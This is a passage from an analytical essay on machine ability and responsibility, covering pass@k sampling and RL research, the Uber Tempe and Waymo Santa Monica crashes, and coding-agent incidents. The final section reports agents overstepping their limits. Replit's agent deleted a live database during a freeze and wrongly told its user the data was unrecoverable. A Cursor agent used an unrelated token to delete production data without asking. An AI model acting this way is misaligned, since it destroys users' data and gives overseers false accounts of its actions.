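| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries. Does that mean the model is able to solve the problem?

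According to the bare modal analysis, a model that fails a test and passes on another try is able to pass it, because one possible success is enough. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text has some chance of being sampled, so this analysis counts a language model as able to produce any finite text. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited tries. Taken literally, that definition puts nearly every problem inside the boundary, though their experiments stop at 64 tries.

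On the success view, the model is not able to solve the problem unless the context calls for a very low standard, because on average fewer than 3 of its 256 attempts succeed. A harmful capability might call for such a standard, since even one success may be unacceptable.

Under Harding and Sharadin's account, whether the model has the ability depends on why the other 99% of answers fail. If the model isn't trying to do the task in those cases and succeeds whenever it does try, it has the ability. If it tries every time and usually gets the problem wrong, it has the ability only if it would be reliable under some other background conditions.

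It also matters whether anyone can recognise the right answer. If a program can check the answers, an engineer can sample 256 of them and keep one that passes. The model, the sampler and the checker then form a system that solves the problem 92% of the time. Without a checker, the user has 256 answers and can't tell which two or three are right.

A model's average score over many problems may not show whether more tries would help. Suppose a model scores 1% on a test of 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any try, it will solve about 92 of them within 256 tries of each. If it always solves one problem and never solves the others, more tries won't help.

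In the opening example, the weights and the prompt were the same on both runs, so when the model failed on the first run, it already had whatever ability it showed on the second. But one success in two tries gives little information about how reliable the model is.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of one dispute about reinforcement learning comes from the choice of standard. The dispute is about training in which a program scores the model's answers by whether the final result is right. Many researchers thought this training taught models new ways to reason.

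Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence against this. On 2,000 difficult maths problems, a model with 7 billion weights solved an average of 9.9% on a single try, and training on those problems raised this to 42.5%. But with 256 tries per problem, the model solved 67.2% before training and 64.3% afterwards. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its starting model however many tries both had.

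Guessing could explain part of this result. Some of the test problems came from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random in that range would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each try. With 1,024 tries at each problem, it would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's competition.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of the model it was trained from, up to 1,024 tries, on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The difference was much smaller on two easier sets of problems, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions. They relied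 on another language model to judge the reasoning, though it judged each solution several times.

Their rule resembles Harding and Sharadin's refusal to count accidental successes, and it is a better test of ability than the final answer alone. But it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' result. They had removed the AIME problems that were easiest to guess and read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Guessing also can't explain the results in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests.

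### New problems, lost problems

A more direct approach is to count the problems that only one of the two models can solve. Wu and colleagues did this for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents, where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding out who directed a film before looking up the director's nationality. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model that learned to write formal specifications for programs.

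| | Problems | Tries per problem | Solved only before training | Solved only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3,404 | 1,024 to 16,384 | 175 | 48 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 100 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| *AuXSpec* | 300 | 256 | 1 | 33 |

Zhai and colleagues read their result as a real expansion of what the model can do, but six problems are too few to show it. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The result for program specifications is much too uneven to be due to chance, but the starting model was still catching up. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256.

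With few tries, many apparent gains are rare successes that the starting model happened to miss. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search model, after training, solved questions its predecessor had failed 16 times, and cites this as direct evidence of new capabilities. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each try fails 16 times in a row 85% of the time. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained version of a model had solved when each version had eight tries. Only five of these gains held up when Yang ran the models again or read the solutions. In the largest batch, of 121 problems, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more tries.

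The best evidence for a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model would have seen it before. A model with 4 billion weights tried each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and never succeeded, so its average chance of success per try was very likely below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no improvement, because it works by strengthening the answers that score better than others, and every answer failed.

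Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. It then improved abruptly and could solve the whole set by the end of training. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen old abilities or produce new ones, depending on how researchers set it up.

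The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model trained only to predict text, and the model's success on school maths problems rose with both 1 try and 32. When the same model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised its success with 1 try but lowered it with 32. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could solve separate problems learned to solve chains of three to five only if they had already seen some chains of two.

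These experiments can't settle what standard an ability has to meet. Wu and colleagues describe hard graph-colouring puzzles on which training raised success on one try from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 tries, both the original model and the trained one solved every puzzle, so Wu and colleagues say that training made existing successes more reliable. But most people would say that a golfer who went from sinking 12% of her putts to 96% had learned to putt. Reinforcement learning gives models new abilities all the time on the success view, while no training ever does on the bare modal analysis, because every text was possible from the start. The counts of new and lost problems matter only for standards in between, such as one success in 256 tries, and nobody has given a reason to think that such a number marks the limit of what a model can do.

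### Revealing an ability or creating one

A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's account, success with that prompt is evidence about the same model that failed earlier. Changing the weights, however slightly, produces a different model, whose success is at most indirect evidence about the old one.

Harding and Sharadin think this evidence is good when a model needs very little further training compared with what it has already had. They suggest the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. But even a little training can add something new. A few examples might teach a model the President's secret telephone number, which wouldn't show that it could have dialled the number before.

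A more useful question is therefore what information the training supplied. Distillation supplies a stronger model's reasoning, so success afterwards is weak evidence of what the starting model could do. Rewarding correct answers supplies much less, because the reward only determines which of the model's own answers become more likely. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied this kind of training to factual questions. The trained models recalled many more facts than the starting models within 64 tries, but the gap narrowed as the number of tries approached 256. We would expect this if the starting models already stored most of those facts but rarely produced them.

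Many small rewards can still add up to a new ability. In the experiment with the robot puzzles, each training step reinforced something the model had written at that point. After hundreds of steps, the model was writing programs that the original would almost never have produced. It would be misleading to say that the original could have solved those puzzles and that training only made it more likely to do so.

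Prompts can supply information too. Suppose a prompt explains the rules of the robot language and shows how to solve a few puzzles, and the model then solves new ones. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can solve them, because it succeeds under some background conditions. That is acceptable as long as we state those conditions when we claim the model has the ability. Someone who can read a Finnish newspaper with a dictionary has a real ability, but not the ability to read Finnish unaided. If a prompt only makes the task clearer or leaves more space for an answer, the model's success is much better evidence that it could have done the task all along.

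Sometimes the help comes from another model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a starting model wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems while the researchers replaced a few of its tokens with the ones its trained version would have chosen. It then solved 19.0% of the problems on one try, almost as many as the trained version's 19.8%. So the two models differ in few choices, and the starting model can write most of a solution itself. But it didn't make those few choices, and a beginner who wins at chess because a master tells her the three moves that matter still isn't able to win on her own, even if she can play all the others.

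## A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian

A car crash can't be rerun the way a tester can rerun a model, so people who say that a self-driving car could have braked have to imagine one of several different versions of events. Investigators worked through many such versions after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, where Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

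### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision moment by moment from the car's records. The table condenses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

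| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | standing still or travelling along the next lane, alternating |
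| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path; alarm, and a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

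The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software failed to predict Herzberg's path in large part because it kept changing her label. It used an object's label and past positions to predict where the object was going, but it discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. Although Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

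Uber had also built the software not to do several things:

- It did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk.
- If avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber allowed, it held off braking for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator got no warning when this second began.
- After that second, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.
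- While it was driving, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off.

Uber limited braking to 0.71 g, but police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph, it would have needed about 88 feet to stop at Uber's limit and about 68 feet with full braking. It had roughly 70 feet left when the software detected the emergency. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, it probably could not have stopped in time. But if full braking had begun 0.3 seconds after that detection, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph instead of 39. The brakes were capable of this, but the software, as Uber had written it, could not have commanded it.

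### Four ways it could have gone differently

One alternative is to keep the software the same and change its input. If the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. Like the bank's claim about Ruth's income, this claim is only about how a fixed program responds to different data.

Another possibility is that the car had run different software. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated a version of its software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

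These simulations are good evidence that better software was possible, but both companies had reasons to want a good result. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its system was designed to detect pedestrians at up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they wrote the new version. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. The ability to act otherwise belonged to Uber's engineers, who could have left Volvo's system on or written different rules.

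Vasquez could also have been watching the road. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that Tempe police had determined she was watching *The Voice*.

The NTSB allowed for a bend in the road that might have kept even an attentive driver from noticing Herzberg at first. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. The NTSB estimated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car needed about 73 feet to stop, so a driver had 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds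 at the car's actual speed, before needing to brake fully.

Vasquez therefore had the specific ability to prevent the crash until a second or so before it happened. By the time she looked up, she had lost that ability, though she still had the general ability to brake for a pedestrian. Most people would still hold her responsible because she lost the specific ability through an earlier choice, just as they would blame a drunk driver who can no longer steer.

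Research on automation complicates her case slightly. The NTSB says people are very poor at watching for the failures of a system that rarely fails. On Jaster's success view, this lowers an operator's ability to catch failures, because she will often miss one even when she intends to watch for it. But this doesn't describe an operator who is watching a television show, because she isn't trying to watch the road.

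The last alternative is a different set of company rules. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Nobody can simulate what a second person would have noticed, but Uber's managers were able to require both measures, since they had used two-person crews before the crash and added the camera system within a year of it.

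Herzberg could also have acted otherwise, by using a crosswalk 380 feet away. There were signs against crossing where she did, though a brick pattern in the median looked like a path. The NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgment.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. By law, the NTSB doesn't assign fault in its investigations.

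### What happened to the operator

In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

To convict her of negligent homicide, the state would have had to prove that her negligence caused Herzberg's death. Her lawyers could have argued about the bend, the lighting and the missing second of braking. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone dies. The plea therefore left open whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg.

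### A model of an attentive driver

The NTSB estimated what an attentive driver would have done in a single crash. Companies and regulators do this for thousands of simulated crashes, so they need a fixed description of the driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that steer themselves in a lane, uses the performance of a simulated skilled and attentive driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that even this regulation introduces two different driver models.

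Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company uses it:

1. Take a situation in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light.
2. Find when the surprise begins and ends. The time between these points is the ramp-up time.
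3. Calculate the driver's response time as a fixed amount plus a multiple of the ramp-up time. The numbers come from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road.
4. Simulate the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result.
5. Compare the collisions and serious injuries with those of Waymo's software.

Step 2 is necessary because real traffic often has no obvious moment to start timing a driver. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes starting the clock when evidence appears that contradicts what the driver expected. If the surprise builds gradually, as when a car drifts out of its lane, the model responds later than to a sudden one. With a fixed amount of 0.6 seconds and a multiple of 0.5, it would respond after 0.8 seconds to a surprise that took 0.4 seconds to build, and after 1.6 seconds to one that took 2 seconds.

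No real person drives like this all the time, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. A real driver also has to choose which way to swerve without knowing which will turn out best. The standard is demanding in these respects. In simulations from 2022, NIEON prevented 62% of crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report.

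Waymo can also make the standard stricter or looser by changing the fixed part of the response time. It assumes a quicker driver for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than for collisions with vehicles. The software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON across each group of similar situations, even if it does worse in some individual situations.

We can test whether a careful human would have avoided the crash by replacing whatever was driving the car with a standard driver, called a reference driver. This resembles McCarthy and Hayes's cut, except that they allowed any output, whereas a reference driver does only what a person of a stated kind would do. A crash can therefore be preventable in this sense even if the software could not have prevented it.

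### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

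The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms the speed of 17 mph and adds details from video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

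In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that Waymo's comparison begins too late. He thinks the company was using NIEON or something like it, which tests how a driver reacts once the child is visible. A careful driver would have been more cautious before that, because drivers should expect a child to step out between cars outside a school at drop-off. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said in the same article that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before she emerged.

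The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) has also opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution before the girl appeared, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

Waymo's own research makes the distinction that Koopman relies on. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) separates avoiding a conflict from responding to one that has begun, and uses NIEON to study only the response. The problem is not limited to Waymo. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain that simulated tests of self-driving cars concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't give a complete picture of good driving.

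### How the choice of driver changes the verdict

Waymo hasn't said how far away the car was when the girl appeared, or what response time its model used. But a rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of driver. Suppose that the attentive driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 0.8 g without swerving. To hit the girl at 14 mph after starting at 17, the car must have been about 29 feet away when she came into view. If we keep that distance and change the driver, we get these results:

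| Driver | Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as it happened | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Waymo's attentive human | 17 mph | about 14 mph |
| The same human, 0.2 seconds slower to respond | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| The same human, 0.2 seconds quicker to respond | 17 mph | about 9 mph |
| The same human, driving more slowly | 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| The same human, driving more slowly still | 14 mph | stops just in time |

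Waymo's car did better than an attentive human driving at the same speed, but worse than one driving 3 mph slower. Assuming a different human response time, between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds, would change the highest speed at which the human could stop in time by less than 1 mph. Waymo's car reacted faster than the human would have, so by the same calculation it would have avoided the girl if it had been going about 1 mph slower.

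The verdicts differ in what they hold fixed. Waymo's comparison fixes the car's speed and position when the girl appeared, so it can't count the speed as a mistake. This is a sensible way to test the car's reactions, and the company's claim about those is plausible. Koopman fixes only the street and the time of day, and lets the driver choose the speed. His comparison is closer to what parents want to know, but it is much harder to turn into a number, because somebody has to decide how slowly a careful person drives past a queue of cars at a school. It is easy to choose 14 mph after learning that 14 mph would have been slow enough.

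Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a third possible standard, the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A car can do better than this driver over millions of miles and still drive too fast past a school. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of a local street safety group said that more Waymo cars, with better street design, would make children safer. She seems to have been comparing the cars with ordinary drivers. The Teamsters union, which fears for drivers' jobs, called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

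In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, a reference driver it developed with the Delft University of Technology. The company describes ReD as a "careful, competent" human benchmark for avoiding collisions. This wording is close to Koopman's, but ReD would meet his objection only if it also slows down before there is anyone to avoid.

### A reasonable alternative design

US product liability law largely avoids the question of what a machine could have done. Under an influential statement of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product's design is defective if two things are true:

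- A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm.
- Leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

The injured person usually has to propose an alternative design and show that it was practical. A court then considers what that design would have cost, how much safer it would have been, and whether it would have created new dangers.

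The alternatives here are designs the manufacturer could have chosen. In the Tempe case, one alternative was to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber and Volvo had thought it was incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, they changed the frequency of Uber's radars and worked out which system should have priority. This is strong evidence that the alternative was practical, though it may have been expensive in 2018.

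Another candidate is software without the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, a car that brakes hard for a false alarm could be hit from behind, so a court would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of braking sooner.

No court decided any of this. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. The design test also doesn't fully fit a prototype that Uber was testing and had not sold, so a lawsuit might have relied on ordinary negligence instead. Federal law bars the NTSB's report from evidence in a suit for damages. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a company's later improvements to prove that its earlier design was defective, but can use them to prove that a better design was feasible if the company denies it.

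For the Santa Monica crash, the obvious alternative is software that drives more slowly past queues of cars near a school at drop-off time. Such a rule would delay passengers by a few seconds, and it would have to apply on every similar street, which makes it a fairer standard than a speed chosen to fit one crash. Some states use other tests. In California, an injured person can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or show that the design caused her injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

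These tests are easier to apply to a machine than most accounts of ability, because they don't depend on whether the software tried to stop, had beliefs about the child or was free to act otherwise. But someone must be able to say what the better design is. That is easy for a rule about speed, but difficult for a neural network, where the alternative may be a different set of several million weights. In practice, a lawyer would probably point to a later version or a competitor's system, as the NTSB did when it compared Uber's software with Volvo's.

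### Whom people blame

Jurors and voters don't always reason like the NTSB. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave people descriptions of imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. The researchers varied who made a mistake and asked how much blame each driver deserved.

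When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Tempe was such a case, since the software failed to predict Herzberg's path and Vasquez failed to watch the road. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries set the standards for such cars, they may blame faulty software too little. But participants read only a short description, while jurors at a trial might hear an expert spend a day explaining the missing second of braking.

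People can also be harsh on self-driving cars. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado asked people about mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. Participants took difficulty into account for both humans and machines, which suggests they considered what the driver could reasonably have done. But they blamed automated cars more than human drivers overall, even in situations that were harder for a machine.

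Julian De Freitas and colleagues looked at why this might happen in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025). In three experiments with about 5,000 participants in total, they described accidents that were another driver's fault. When the innocent car was self-driving, participants paid more attention to it and were more likely to think about how it might have behaved differently. They also judged its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position.

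These results don't contradict Awad and colleagues, who studied cars in which a human could have stepped in. The machine may get less of the blame when people can easily imagine that human not making the mistake. But if the only other driver is the one at fault, people still look for something the self-driving car could have done differently, and they can almost always find something, such as Waymo's car going 1 mph slower.

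People can blame a machine without believing it has free will. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall gave people descriptions of humanlike robots and asked what the robots were capable of. Those who thought a robot had conscious feelings were also more willing to say it had free will. Few people think a car has feelings, so when people say it could have stopped, they are probably thinking of a better car or driver.

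## A coding agent that deletes a database

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands on a programmer's computer as well as write text. Unlike software that brakes a car, it usually has time to consult someone before acting, and when it does damage, people tend to say that it could have asked first.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, lost records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told him he couldn't restore them, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

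A similar deletion in April 2026 is much better documented, because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts, including the command that caused it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, at work in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for trying out changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

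1. The agent found that some login details didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for a token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

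The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution".

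That sentence is weak evidence about what the agent could have done, since models often explain their own behavior wrongly, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether Lemkin could restore his data. There is better evidence that Crane's agent could have asked him first. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer, and coding agents routinely ask their users questions. Nothing outside the agent prevented it from asking, so it had the specific ability to ask, in the ordinary sense. An engineer could find out how likely it was to ask by rebuilding the staging environment with dummy data and running the task a few hundred times. Labelling the volume "live customer data" in half of the runs would show whether the agent responds to the most important reason not to delete it.

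### Three conditions for responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition of responsibility that a programmer could apply to such an agent, or even build into one. An agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- *Control*: it had control over the action.
- *Causation*: the action caused the outcome.
- *Knowledge*: it believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else.

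Beckers assumes that a machine has control whenever its program runs correctly, and represents its action as a variable with several possible values. Like McCarthy and Hayes's cut, this takes for granted that the agent had options and leaves out how it picked one. We can therefore use the definition to work out what follows if the agent could have asked, but not to determine whether it could have.

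Beckers compares this definition with two others. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed one in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), which aims to make precise the idea that we can reasonably demand that a responsible agent should have acted otherwise. Beckers assembles the other from the ideas of Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who defined degrees of blameworthiness in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) but didn't define responsibility itself.

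All three definitions include a causal condition, but they test it differently. For Braham and van Hees, an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome. The agent's command, the token's wide powers and the live data on the volume together guaranteed PocketOS's loss, and the other two would not have guaranteed it without the command. Braham and van Hees's test covers only direct effects. Beckers extends it to chains of events, and adds that there must be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome through the same chain or part of it.

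Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a test that Halpern developed with Pearl. We look for the smallest set of events such that changing them would have changed the outcome, and we may hold some other facts as they actually were. An action is a cause if it belongs to such a set.

The tests can give different results when agents work in teams. Suppose a lead agent sends a delete command and orders a helper to send the same command, and both commands arrive at once, either of which would have been enough. On Halpern and Pearl's test, only the lead agent caused the loss, because changing its action alone would have stopped both commands. On Beckers's test, the helper caused it too. In the original version of this example, by Ines Rosenberg and Clark Glymour, a gang and its leader shoot a man together. Rosenberg and Glymour call it morally intolerable to say that only the leader caused his death. Their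 objection is strong for gangs, and it matters for software too, because an engineer who looked only for causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense might leave the helper unchanged.

### Delete or ask first

The knowledge conditions differ more sharply. Let *L* be the loss of the live data, *a* the action that the agent took and *a′* an alternative. Pr(*L* | *a*) is the probability, by the agent's own lights before it acts, that the data will be lost if it does *a*. C(*a*) is the probability, also by its own lights, that doing *a* will *cause* the loss. The agent meets the condition if there is an alternative for which:

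- Braham and van Hees: C(*a*) > C(*a′*)
- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: Pr(*L* | *a*) > Pr(*L* | *a′*)
- Beckers: Pr(*L* | *a*) > Pr(*L* | *a′*), or these are equal and C(*a*) > C(*a′*)

Suppose the agent can either delete the volume or ask Crane first, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the volume holds live data. If it asked, Crane would say no and the agent would leave the volume alone. The volume does hold live data, and the agent deletes it without asking. The table gives the verdicts for this case and three variations. Every row uses Beckers's test for causes, so the verdicts differ only because of the knowledge conditions.

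| What the agent believes | Chance of loss: delete / ask | Chance of causing it: delete / ask | Braham and van Hees | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else threatens the data | 20% / 0% | 20% / 0% | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| The volume is certainly for testing only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | not responsible | not responsible | not responsible |
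| A clean-up job will delete the volume tonight anyway | 20% / 20% | 20% / 0% | responsible | not responsible | responsible |
| A clean-up job may be about to lock and erase the volume | 20% / 12% | 8% / 12% | not responsible | responsible | responsible |

If the agent knows that a clean-up job will delete the volume tonight, deleting it now does not increase the risk of losing it, so the agent is not responsible on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. Beckers objects that if each member of a ten-person firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them affects the prisoner's chances, and the condition implies that nobody is responsible for his death. Braham and van Hees avoid this result because each member could have made sure that he himself did not cause the death.

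The last row needs a contrived story, modelled on Beckers's bomb example. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a faulty clean-up job is about to start. The job would lock the volume, so that the agent's own command would fail, and then erase everything. It would also send a spare erase command if the agent had a question waiting for an answer. So if the agent asks and the job starts, the question helps to cause the loss, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Deleting causes the loss only if the job doesn't start, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. In fact the job doesn't start, and the agent's command destroys the data. The agent chose the option that was less likely to make it a cause, so on Braham and van Hees's condition it is not responsible, although it knowingly raised the risk of loss from 12% to 20%.

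Beckers's condition gives the more plausible verdict in both disputed rows. It does less well when it comes to degrees. Beckers measures the degree of responsibility as

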